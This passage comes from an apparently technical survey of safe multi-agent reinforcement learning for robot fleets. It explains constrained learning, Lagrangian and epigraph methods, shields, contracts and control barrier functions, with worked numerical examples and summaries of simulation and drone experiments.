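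If the failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is below 0.1%. One in a million hours is also the highest rate that performance level d allows for functions such as braking and detecting people.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues show that the number of agents matters even when each one is almost always safe. Their method, Def-MARL, builds the safety limit into the learning problem and is designed to prevent all violations. After training with eight agents, 99.8% of agents stayed safe in tests with 32, and 99.5% in tests with 512. These rates are close, but they mean an average of about 0.06 unsafe agents per run with 32 agents and 2.6 with 512. When the agents also exchanged information about the limits they were using, 99.9% of the 512 stayed safe, which still leaves about one unsafe agent in every two runs.

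Failures in a real fleet may not be independent either, because robots that share a policy also share its mistakes. If the policy misjudges a new type of rack, every robot that passes one may make the same error, so a year's worth of failures could happen in one afternoon.

### How long a test would have to run

If a policy has a failure rate $\lambda$ and failures occur independently, the chance that it runs for $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours, the test has to be long enough that a policy at that limit would pass only 5% of the time:

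$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-6}} \approx 3.0 \text{ million hours}$$

One robot running 20 hours a day would need about 410 years to complete the test. A hundred robots would need just over four years, and 1,000 robots would need 150 days. A test with 1,000 robots would be short enough to be practical, but it would expose people to the whole fleet before anyone had established that the robots were safe.

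The test also requires the robots to have no failures. If one occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours. A policy with half the permitted failure rate would complete the original 3 million hours without a failure only 22% of the time. An operator who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a policy with a failure rate well below the limit.

The result then applies only to the policy and conditions tested. Retraining changes the policy, so in principle the count starts again. A larger fleet changes the conditions, and Wang and colleagues note that agents trained in a small team may struggle in a larger one.

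### What simulation, reward design and scale can fix

Developers have a good reply to much of this. Robots can make their early mistakes in simulation, where collisions injure nobody. Designers can watch the results, correct the reward and train again, and with more computing power they can cover far more situations. The experiments support this approach. In Pham and colleagues' test, raising the penalty from 100 to 200 halved the number of collisions without a noticeable loss of reward. In Tirumala and colleagues' work on robot soccer, skills learned in simulation carried over, at least in part, to a real pitch.

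Simulation also makes long tests practical. If 100 computers each simulate one robot at 1,000 times real speed, they produce 3 million robot-hours in 30 hours. Developers can also set up rare events, such as thousands of encounters at blind corners, instead of waiting for them to occur.

This reply largely answers the objection about unsafe exploration, as long as learning stops before the robots go to work. It also makes developers much more likely to find a faulty reward or a dangerous interaction in time. A policy trained only on reward may well be safe enough, but its reward does not establish that, so the evidence has to come from separate measurements of how often it fails.

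A simulated test measures only the failures that the simulator can produce. Suppose the test runs for 3 million hours without a failure, but 1% of real working hours involve something the simulator leaves out, such as people kneeling to pick up dropped items. If the policy fails once per 1,000 of those hours, its overall rate is at least $0.01 \times 0.001 = 10^{-5}$ per hour, ten times the limit. Running the same simulation for longer would not reveal this. Developers need data from real operation to find out what the simulator leaves out, and the rarest situations take the longest to appear.

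## Learning under explicit safety limits

In constrained learning, the designer states how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable, and training searches for the policy with the highest reward within that limit. A designer who instead penalises collisions has to guess how large a penalty will make them rare enough.

### The constrained Markov game

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game in which each agent $i$ also has a cost function $C_i$ and a limit $d_i$. The cost is separate from the reward. It could be 1 for every time step in which a robot is less than half a metre from another robot, and 0 otherwise. In a cooperative game with a shared reward $R$, the agents look for the joint policy that solves

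$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R^t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_i^t\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every agent } i$$

A joint policy is feasible if it meets every limit. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) uses this model with one or more costs per agent, which depend at each step on the state and that agent's own action. Other agents still influence these costs by changing the state. In the paper's example, a car that runs a red light might not endanger any pedestrians itself, but the traffic it disrupts can do so a little later.

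### How the weight on safety rises and falls

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. With a single agent and a single limit, it uses the function

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost and $\lambda$ the multiplier, or weight on safety. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a larger $\lambda$ can make $L$ as low as one likes. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value of $L$ is the return itself, at $\lambda = 0$. So if $\lambda$ always takes the value that is worst for the policy, only feasible policies can score well, and the best of them is the one with the highest return.

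Practical algorithms approximate this by alternating between two steps. They improve the policy for the current $\lambda$, then measure its average cost $\hat J_C$ and update the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

Suppose a robot may spend at most 2 time steps per episode, on average, too close to others, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1. A shortcut earns 0.95 more reward but adds one time step too close, so the robot gains from it only while $\lambda$ is below 0.95.

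| Update | Measured cost | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ | Does the shortcut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.1 × (6 − 2) = +0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 × (3 − 2) = +0.1 | 1.0 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |

The designer no longer needs to know the right penalty in advance. However, the robot exceeded its limit before the first two updates, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator. The penalty weight can also keep swinging around the right value, which makes the robot's behaviour swing too.

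Rare events make the swings worse. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, the policy is exactly at that limit, and each update uses a batch of 16 episodes, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots. About 85% of batches contain no collision, so $\lambda$ falls. A batch with one collision gives an estimate of 0.0625, more than six times the limit, and $\lambda$ jumps. The errors cancel out over many updates, but each one changes the policy.

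### What different limits permit

A limit on expected cost controls only the average, so a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode allows one collision per 100 episodes. If an episode is a three-minute trip and 1,000 robots each make 200 trips a day, the fleet can have 2,000 collisions a day and still meet the limit. Allowing only one collision per million robot-hours would require a limit of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ collisions per trip, a rate far too small to estimate from 16 episodes.

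Averages also hide how the cost is distributed. Suppose policy A brings a robot too close to a person for one time step in every episode. Policy B has no such steps in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the remaining one the robot gets stuck beside someone for 100 steps. If $C$ is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, four kinds of limit judge the two policies as follows:

| Kind of limit | Example | Policy A | Policy B |
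|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Mean of $C$ at most 1 | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
| Probability of a violation | $C > 0$ in at most 5% of episodes | Fails (100%) | Passes (1%) |
| Tail risk | Mean of $C$ in the worst 1% of episodes at most 10 | Passes (1) | Fails (100) |
| Every state | $C = 0$ in every episode | Fails | Fails |

A tail-risk limit suits harms that grow with exposure, and a probability limit suits cases where any violation is about equally bad. A limit on every state is closest to a rule such as "never drive into a person", but it still relies on the designer to define the unsafe states correctly. Gu and colleagues limit average cost, while several newer methods try to keep every state safe.

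### Updating agents in turn

If two robots at a crossing learn at the same time, both may start going first more often, causing more collisions. Gu and colleagues therefore update the agents one at a time, in random order, so that each can account for the changes already made.

For example, robot 1 updates first, and its probability of going in a certain situation rises from 0.5 to 0.6. When robot 2 updates, it weights the cases in the data where robot 1 went by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$. If both robots went and the advantage was −10, robot 2 learns from a value of −12.

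Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) gives each agent a small optimisation problem. In the notation of *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simplified to one agent, the change $\Delta\theta$ in the network's parameters solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top \Delta\theta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta \le \delta$$

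Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and the cost, and $c$ is the measured cost minus the limit. If the cost is 1.5 and the limit is 2, then $c = -0.5$, and the update may raise the predicted cost by up to 0.5. The last condition defines the trust region. It keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, approximated using the matrix $H$, below $\delta$. If no update meets both conditions, MACPO takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost.

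Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers the expected return and keeps every agent's expected cost within its limit after every update. The proof uses an upper bound on agent $i$'s new cost:

$$J_i(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le J_i(\pi_{\text{old}}) + (\text{predicted effect of agent } i\text{'s own update}) + \nu \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_h, \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

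$D_h$ is the largest divergence between agent $h$'s old and new policies in any state, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest cost advantage in absolute value. Other agents' updates affect this bound only through the size of $D_h$. Therefore, if every agent changes its policy by a small enough amount, each can plan its update from its own costs without violating another agent's limit.

The theorem assumes that the initial policies are feasible, that the agents know the advantages exactly and that each policy receives the full state. It also requires very small updates. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, $\nu$ is 39,600. Even if an agent's current cost is 0, its limit is 1 and its own update has no predicted effect on the cost, the bound guarantees the limit only while all the agents' divergences total at most about 0.000025.

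The practical version of MACPO allows each agent a divergence of 0.0065 in the simulated walking tasks, about 250 times as much. It limits the average divergence over the states the agents visited, not the maximum over all states, and it estimates costs from samples. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that updates using such approximations do not guarantee that every run meets the constraints. The idealised theorem would not guarantee this either, because it limits only the expected cost.

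MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues introduced alongside MACPO, also updates the agents in turn. It replaces MACPO's constrained optimisation with PPO's clipped objective and subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. This makes it easier to program and usually faster, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee that hard constraints are met.

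### Benchmarks with one robot and several agents

Gu and colleagues built two simulated benchmarks, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, to test their algorithms. In most of the tasks, the agents control parts of the same robot. For example, one agent may control a running robot's front legs and another its back legs. These agents have to coordinate, but unlike warehouse robots, they do not meet at crossings or compete for space.

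| Task | Agents | A time step costs 1 if | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot in a bent corridor) | 2 or 4 | The robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant (longer robot in a corridor) | 2, 3 or 6 | The robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over | 1 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 2, 3 or 6 | A moving obstacle is less than 9 m away | 5 |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole | 2 or 14 | The peg enters a forbidden area | 30 |

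MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both started with unsafe policies and quickly reduced their costs to zero or nearly zero. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian sometimes corrected too little early in training because it takes only five gradient steps per update. Three algorithms without constraints, including ordinary MAPPO, went well over the limits.

MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. On the Ant tasks it also earned more than ordinary MAPPO, so constraints do not always reduce reward. But neither method earned more than HAPPO, an unconstrained algorithm that also updates agents in turn. Gu and colleagues tested only in simulation and left physical robots to future work.

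The formal limits are weaker than they may appear because later costs are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot could avoid the walls for the first 460 steps of a 1,000-step episode, stay beside one for the remaining 540, and still meet the ManyAgent Ant limit of 1, with a discounted total cost of about 0.98. The near-zero costs in the experiments indicate that the trained policies did not do this.

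### When no violation is acceptable

The Lagrangian method has trouble when the limit is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so $\hat J_C - d$ is never below zero and the multiplier $\lambda$ can rise but never fall. If the measured costs are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, $\lambda$ goes up twice and stays there. A later violation produces a very large gradient, because its effect on the policy is proportional to $\lambda$.

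Zhang and colleagues found this instability in their experiments with MAPPO-Lagrangian. They report that its official code uses a step size of only $10^{-7}$ for the multiplier $\lambda$, although Gu and colleagues' paper lists 0.001. With such a small step, $\lambda$ hardly changes, so it acts much like a fixed penalty. Starting it at 1 generally led to frequent violations, and starting it at 5 made the agents safe but poor at the task. When Zhang and colleagues raised the step size to 0.003, the multiplier adapted, but training became unstable.

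Zhang and colleagues' own method, Def-MARL, uses the epigraph form, which replaces the multiplier with a budget for the task. Let $J(\pi)$ now be the task cost, such as travel time, and let $h(\pi)$ be the worst safety value over the whole run, positive if any state was unsafe and negative if all were safe with some margin. The original problem is to minimise $J$ while keeping $h \le 0$. The epigraph form instead looks for the smallest budget $z$ for which

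$$\min_\pi\ \max\big\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi) - z\big\} \le 0$$

The maximum is at most zero only if the policy is safe and also stays within the budget. Suppose there are three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Task cost $J$ | Safety value $h$ | Maximum for $z = 10$ | Maximum for $z = 12$ | Maximum for $z = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 12 | −0.1 | 2 | **0** | −0.1 |
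| Slow | 20 | −0.6 | 10 | 8 | **−0.6** |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. A budget of 10 is too small, because even the lowest value is above zero. A budget of 12 is just enough, and the method picks the moderate policy, which is the best safe one. With a budget of 25, the method picks the slow policy for its larger safety margin and wastes time.

This trains more stably because $z$ is subtracted from the task cost and never multiplies anything, so a large $z$ does not produce large gradients. Def-MARL trains its policies with many random values of the budget $z$, which each policy takes as an input. During execution, each agent searches for the smallest budget at which its own safety network predicts no violation. In theory, connected agents should all adopt the largest of these budgets, but Zhang and colleagues found that the agents did about equally well without exchanging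 budgets.

The safety network can be wrong, so Def-MARL can also require a margin. In a task where three agents had to form a line, a larger margin gave fewer violations:

| Required margin | Agents that stayed safe | Average task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The safest setting raised the average task cost by about a quarter. These percentages come from 96 simulated runs, with 288 agents in total, so the 100% result does not rule out a violation rate of, say, 0.5%.

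*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that act at irregular intervals. Hard safety limits make the value function jump at the edge of the safe region, and neural networks approximate such jumps badly. In a small test problem with a known solution, a network trained with collision penalties gave values so far off that the researchers divided them by 20 to fit them on the same chart. The network trained with the epigraph form stayed close to the true values.

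Their method computes the best budget during training, so agents do not have to search for one while acting. In their tests, budgets smaller than this sharply increased violations and lowered the task cost only slightly, while larger budgets reduced violations but raised the task cost. Across simulated navigation and walking tasks, the method had the lowest or nearly the lowest violations and task costs of six methods, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Wang and colleagues adapted the other methods to irregular intervals themselves and did not test on robots.

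### Agents that exchange information only with neighbours

Centralised training gives the algorithm access to every agent's multiplier, but this may be impossible if agents learn in different places or belong to different owners. Each agent still needs some idea of the others' multipliers, because its actions can push a neighbour over the neighbour's limit. In a distributed primal-dual method, each agent updates its own policy (the primal variable) and multiplier (the dual variable), and learns about the other agents' multipliers through messages.

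In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each agent keeps estimates of all the multipliers and exchanges them only with its immediate neighbours. Suppose three agents form a chain, and agent 3's multiplier rises by 0.3. The algorithm multiplies the change by the number of agents, giving 0.9, and splits this equally between agent 3's estimate and that of its neighbour, agent 2. The three agents' estimates of this multiplier rise by 0, 0.45 and 0.45, an average of 0.3. As neighbours keep averaging their estimates, all three increases approach 0.3, although agent 1 never communicates directly with agent 3.

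The agents spread information about their policy parameters in the same way. To keep the computation manageable, each agent ignores rewards and costs beyond a certain distance in the network. The resulting error shrinks exponentially as that distance grows, but the agents must communicate more.

An earlier method, Safe Dec-PG, also searches for policies and multipliers without central control. Gu and colleagues object that it makes neighbouring agents agree on shared parameters, which can prevent them from learning the different roles they need.

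Dai and colleagues prove that their policies converge to a point where small changes no longer improve the Lagrangian. They note that this does not guarantee a feasible policy, so agents could settle on one that exceeds their limits. They tested whether agents stay within their limits in a simulated wireless network, where 25 transmitters share 16 access points and each transmitter has a limit on how often it may transmit. Exceeding that limit wastes capacity but does not injure anyone.

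### Tests in simulation and on drones

Zhang and colleagues also ran Def-MARL on small four-rotor Crazyflie drones. One task was the narrow corridor from their simulations, again with no goal assigned to any particular drone. In the other, the inspection task, two drones had to keep a moving third drone in view without coming too close to it.

| Test | Agents | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Six simulated navigation tasks | 3 | 1.0–2.1% of agents, depending on the task |
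| Simulated target task | 512 | 0.5% of agents |
| Corridor, real drones | 3 | None in 16 runs |
| Corridor, real drones | 7 | None in 9 runs |
| Inspection, real drones | 2 | None in 16 runs |

Training went no higher than 16 agents, because the central computation ran out of graphics memory.

For comparison, the team used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead with a model of how the drones move. In the corridor, a central planner with the same task cost function never succeeded, because it sent only the closest drone toward the goals. When the researchers assigned each drone a goal, the planner succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. A decentralised version with assigned goals succeeded in 10 of 16, and drones came too close to each other in some runs. These results are weak grounds for preferring learning in general, because Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other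 planners can solve the corridor task with assigned goals and extra collision-avoidance methods.

In the inspection task, the central planner was also safe in all 16 runs, but the drones lost sight of their target for an average of 206 time steps under the planner, compared with 86 under Def-MARL.

The drone results are the strongest physical evidence for these methods, but 16 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 17% at 95% confidence. The drones flew among fixed obstacles and other drones, with no people in the space. Def-MARL's theory leaves out sensor noise, disturbances such as wind, and communication delays. Its safety guarantee requires an optimal policy and an exact safety network, and Zhang and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds when training only approximates them.

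## Checking actions before they are carried out

Training under a constraint can make dangerous actions rare, but it does not guarantee that the trained policy will never choose one. A run-time check sits between the policy and the motors, tests each action against a safety rule, and replaces any action that would break the rule. A protective stop is a simple check that can only brake. Shields and control barrier functions can choose among many replacement actions, so the robots can often keep working. These methods can also account for several robots' actions at once.

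### How a shield works

A shield enforces a formal rule, such as "two robots never occupy the same cell". ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended the idea from one learning agent to several. In their example, two robots share a corridor of six cells, and each can move left, move right or stay. Building and using the shield takes four steps:

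1. The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The core of the rule is $\Box\,\neg(\text{distance} = 0)$, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". The full rule also forbids the robots to swap places.
2. The designer supplies an abstract model of the environment. For the corridor, it contains only the distance between the robots and how each joint action changes it. The robots still have to learn everything else, including where the rewards are.
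3. Software computes the safe joint actions. It starts with all states that obey the rule and deletes any state in which every joint action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. A joint action is safe if it can lead only to states that are left.
4. At run time, the shield passes safe joint actions on and replaces unsafe ones.

The repeated deletion in step 3 makes the shield act early enough to prevent a collision. A robot travelling at 2 m/s towards a rack one metre away has not hit anything yet, but it needs 1.4 m to stop. The procedure deletes such states, so the shield has to slow the robot down before it enters one of them.

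When the two robots in the corridor stand side by side, three of the nine joint actions are unsafe:

| | Right robot moves left | Right robot stays | Right robot moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left robot moves left** | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| **Left robot stays** | Collision | Safe | Safe |
| **Left robot moves right** | Collision | Collision | Safe |

Suppose the left robot chooses to stay and the right robot chooses to move left. The shield makes the right robot stay too and subtracts 1 from its reward, so that its policy learns to avoid that choice. The shield should intervene only when necessary and change as few robots' actions as possible. Oddly, this can mean that if the robots drive at each other, the shield makes one of them reverse, because stopping both would change two actions.

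The shield also works during training, so the robots can explore without colliding. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on six problems in grid worlds and a simulated navigation task, with two learning algorithms. The shields prevented unsafe states throughout training and did not make the final policies worse. Policies trained with collision penalties alone did not always avoid collisions.

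### One shield for everyone, or one for each area

A central shield checks the joint action of the whole fleet, and the computation required to build it grows exponentially with the number of robots. In the aisle with a passing bay, two robots have 132 joint states and 25 joint actions, so there are 3,300 combinations to check. Four robots in the same aisle have about 7.4 million combinations. The shield must also receive every robot's chosen action before any of them moves, so the whole fleet depends on one computer and its network.

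ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also built factored shields, each of which monitors only part of the state space. A warehouse could have one for each crossing. A robot joins a shield when it enters that shield's area and leaves the shield when it exits. The shields run side by side, so a large fleet needs more shields but not larger ones. Each can still handle only a limited number of robots. A shield computed for two robots at a crossing offers no guarantee for a third, so another part of the system has to keep the third out.

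### Separate checks that still fit together

A decentralised shield gives each robot its own list of permitted actions, chosen so that every combination is safe and the robots don't need to communicate before they act. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes how Melcer, Amato and Tripakis built such lists in 2022. Their method starts from one joint action known to be safe, then adds actions to each robot's list as long as every resulting combination remains safe.

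Suppose two robots meet at a crossing, and the only unsafe combination is both going at once. The method starts with only "wait" on each robot's list of allowed actions. It can add "go" to robot 1's list because robot 2 can only wait, but it can't then add "go" to robot 2's list because both robots could go at once.

| Type of shield | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Safe outcomes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
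| Central | Go or wait, but not both robots go | Go or wait, but not both robots go | None |
| Each action must be safe whatever the other robot does | Wait | Wait | Either robot going |
| Decentralised lists, built as above | Go or wait | Wait | Robot 2 going |

Robot 2 has to wait even if robot 1 has decided to wait too. If robot 2 is carrying the urgent order, the fleet loses time to a restriction that a central shield would not impose.

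Adalat and colleagues' own method uses contracts, which assign each agent a lasting obligation. The actions permitted to the other agents can depend on that obligation being met. At the crossing, one contract could oblige robot 2 to wait and another could oblige robot 1 to wait. Training can then show which contract earns more reward.

One of the test problems, Pressure Plate, makes the benefit clearer. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. A shield that accounts for every action the other two could take has to keep the runner out of the doorways, since either could step off a plate. A contract obliges them to stay on the plates, so the runner can go through.

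Reasoning of this kind can be circular. If robot 1 is safe as long as robot 2 meets its obligation, and robot 2 is safe as long as robot 1 meets its own, these two facts don't prove that either robot is safe. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, avoids this problem by ordering the agents and letting each rely only on those before it, as a car in a line could rely on the one ahead.

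Adalat and colleagues instead check all the obligations together. Their software records in each state whether every obligation still holds, then deletes states as it would for a central shield. A state stays only if every agent has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions leads to a remaining state. The software certifies a contract if the starting state remains and the obligations together imply the overall safety rule. Each agent must also be able to work out from its own information which actions it is currently permitted.

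All of this happens before training and produces a library of certified contracts. During training, a selection algorithm tries the contracts and favours those with the highest recent team reward. It changes contracts only between episodes. Because every contract in the library is safe, a bad choice lowers the team's reward but does not break the rule.

### How the contract method performed

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated problems:

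| Problem | Safety rule | Contracts checked | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (RWARE) | An empty robot must not keep blocking one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |
| Railway | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Grid routing | Each agent's reserved route stays clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Foraging | No agent tries to lift an item and fails | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 |
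| Line of cars | Cars neither touch nor fall too far behind | 12,001 | 22 |

Separate shields that make no assumptions about other agents could not enforce the rule directly in the warehouse, grid-routing and Pressure Plate problems. In some warehouse situations, a robot had no permitted action. In the other three problems, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled system with a central shield.

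Contracts added little to training time. In the warehouse, independent PPO took 0.96 hours with contracts and 0.90 hours without any shield, while the centrally controlled system took 1.23 hours. These times exclude building the library, which requires searching through thousands of contracts.

The problems were small, with three learning agents in Pressure Plate and two in each of the others. Several of the rules have little to do with physical danger. The warehouse rule, for example, is about giving way in a queue, and the simulator itself resolves any attempt by two robots to enter the same cell. The results are good evidence that contracts preserve useful cooperation, but much weaker evidence that the method could keep heavy robots apart on a real warehouse floor. Adalat and colleagues' main charts show reward because their proof already rules out violations as long as the abstract model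 is exact.

### Control barrier functions

Shields of this type need a finite list of states, but a real robot's position and speed vary continuously. Control barrier functions suit such systems better. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For two robots at distance $r$ that must stay at least $D$ apart, a simple choice is

$$h = r^2 - D^2$$

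The robots may then take only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin $h$ may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. At $h = 0$ it may not shrink at all, so robots that start in a safe state remain in one.

For two robots driving straight at each other, $dh/dt = 2r \cdot dr/dt$. If $c$ is the speed at which the gap closes, the condition becomes

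$$c \le \frac{\alpha\,(r^2 - D^2)}{2r}$$

The table below shows the limits for $\alpha = 1$ per second and a safety distance of 1 m. The last column assumes the other robot keeps approaching at 1 m/s.

| Distance | $h$ (m²) | Highest closing speed | What the first robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8 | 1.33 m/s | Drive forward at up to 0.33 m/s |
| 2 m | 3 | 0.75 m/s | Back away at 0.25 m/s or more |
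| 1.5 m | 1.25 | 0.42 m/s | Back away at 0.58 m/s or more |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 | Back away at 1 m/s or more |

If the robots start 3 m apart and always approach each other at the highest permitted speed, they are 1.99 m apart after one second, 1.44 m after two and 1.18 m after three. The distance keeps shrinking towards 1 m but never reaches it.

Software usually selects the permitted action closest to the policy's output. If the other robot is standing still 1.5 m away and the policy outputs a speed of 1 m/s, the robot drives at 0.42 m/s.

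### The guarantee depends on the other robot

The limit applies to how fast the gap closes, which depends on both robots. If each robot's check assumes that the other is standing still, the checks allow both to drive at 1.33 m/s when they are 3 m apart. The gap then closes at 2.67 m/s, twice the limit, even though each robot passes its own check. The robots could agree to take half the limit each, which allows 0.67 m/s per robot at 3 m and 0.21 m/s at 1.5 m.

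Alternatively, each robot can measure the other's velocity and compensate for it. This works only if the robot has room to move away. A robot 1.5 m from another that keeps approaching at 1 m/s has to back away at 0.58 m/s. If there is a rack behind it, no action satisfies the condition.

People don't follow the rule either. Someone walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s from 1.5 m away would force it to back up at about 1.2 m/s. A proof that all robots keep their distance can therefore hold when every robot in the fleet runs the same check, but fail as soon as a person, a faulty robot or another company's vehicle enters the area.

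### Learned barriers and barriers inside learned policies

With many robots and limited braking, it is hard to write down a function $h$ for which a permitted action always exists. Some researchers therefore train a neural network to represent $h$. GCBF+ and DGPPO, both from 2025, treat robots and obstacles as points in a graph and use a network that combines information from neighbouring points, so the same network can handle different numbers of robots. Guo, Zhao and colleagues object in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) that such methods generally lack formal guarantees because they rely on learned policies.

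*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a hand-written barrier function and learns the higher-level decisions. A high-level policy chooses one of five driving skills for each vehicle: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lanes to the left, or change lanes to the right. A controller then finds the steering and acceleration that best carry out the skill while meeting a barrier condition for each neighbour within sensor range. The required distance grows with the vehicle's own speed, and the condition includes the neighbour's velocity. Learning can adjust parameters such as $\alpha$ but can't remove the condition.

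Ahmad and colleagues trained the system in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 15 to 40 vehicles. In its main version, 97% of vehicles reached their destination at an intersection and 99% in each of four other road layouts. The best competing method's success rate ranged from 11% at a tollgate to 85% at a roundabout. When they randomly switched off the road-boundary condition half the time, success at the roundabout fell from 99% to 60%, so the system's performance clearly depended heavily on the barrier conditions.

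They also tried to improve the competing methods with larger safety penalties in a layout where the road narrows. Independent PPO's success rate rose from 9% to 58% when the penalty factor went from 1 to 5, then fell to 18% at a factor of 10. Another method got steadily worse as the penalty grew. Barrier conditions avoid this tuning problem because they restrict the action directly, whatever the reward.

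### Constraint-manifold control

Ahmad and colleagues' controller has to solve a small optimisation problem for every agent at every step. Guo and colleagues replaced this with a direct formula. They write the distance rule the other way round and add a slack variable $\mu$, which measures the remaining margin:

$$D^2 - r^2 \le 0 \quad \text{becomes} \quad D^2 - r^2 + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

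In the head-on example, $\mu$ equals $h$, so it is 8 at a distance of 3 m and 0 at 1 m. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller lets $\mu$ change only at a rate that falls to zero as $\mu$ does, so $\mu$ can't become negative. It removes the part of the robot's proposed action that would move the system off the surface, and compensates for the neighbours' motion. A further term pulls the system back if numerical errors push it off the surface.

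Every eight time steps, a learned high-level policy gives each agent a nearby point to aim for. The controller below it is fixed, so the policy doesn't have to adapt to changes in it during training. Guo and colleagues estimated that, with everything else equal, a full training run would take 9.4 hours with this controller, compared with 136.8 hours with a barrier controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step.

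They then measured what each part contributed. The first figure in each cell of the next table is the percentage of agents that stayed safe for the whole run, and the second is the percentage that stayed safe and reached their goals.

| Simulated task | No safety controller | Safety controller only | Safety controller and learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
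| Reach individual goals | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| Form a line | 33.3 / 33.1 | 96.9 / 48.2 | 99.7 / 85.8 |
| Reach goals, car-like steering | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Drones, simple physics | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |
| Drones, detailed physics | 74.2 / 74.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 99.2 |

The fixed controller provided most of the safety, while learning produced most of the additional successes. Guo and colleagues trained with three agents and tested with up to 21 agents or obstacles. The safety rate stayed close to 100%, while competing methods, including DGPPO, did much worse as the space became more crowded.

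Even so, a safety rate of 99.8% means that one agent in 500 breaks the rule during a run of 128 steps (256 for the drones). Guo and colleagues proved that no violations occur, but they assumed continuous control and exact information about the neighbours. The drone tasks were also simulated. Zhang and colleagues flew real drones of the type in the last row, but they were testing Def-MARL, which has no fixed safety controller underneath.

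### Wrong models and late information

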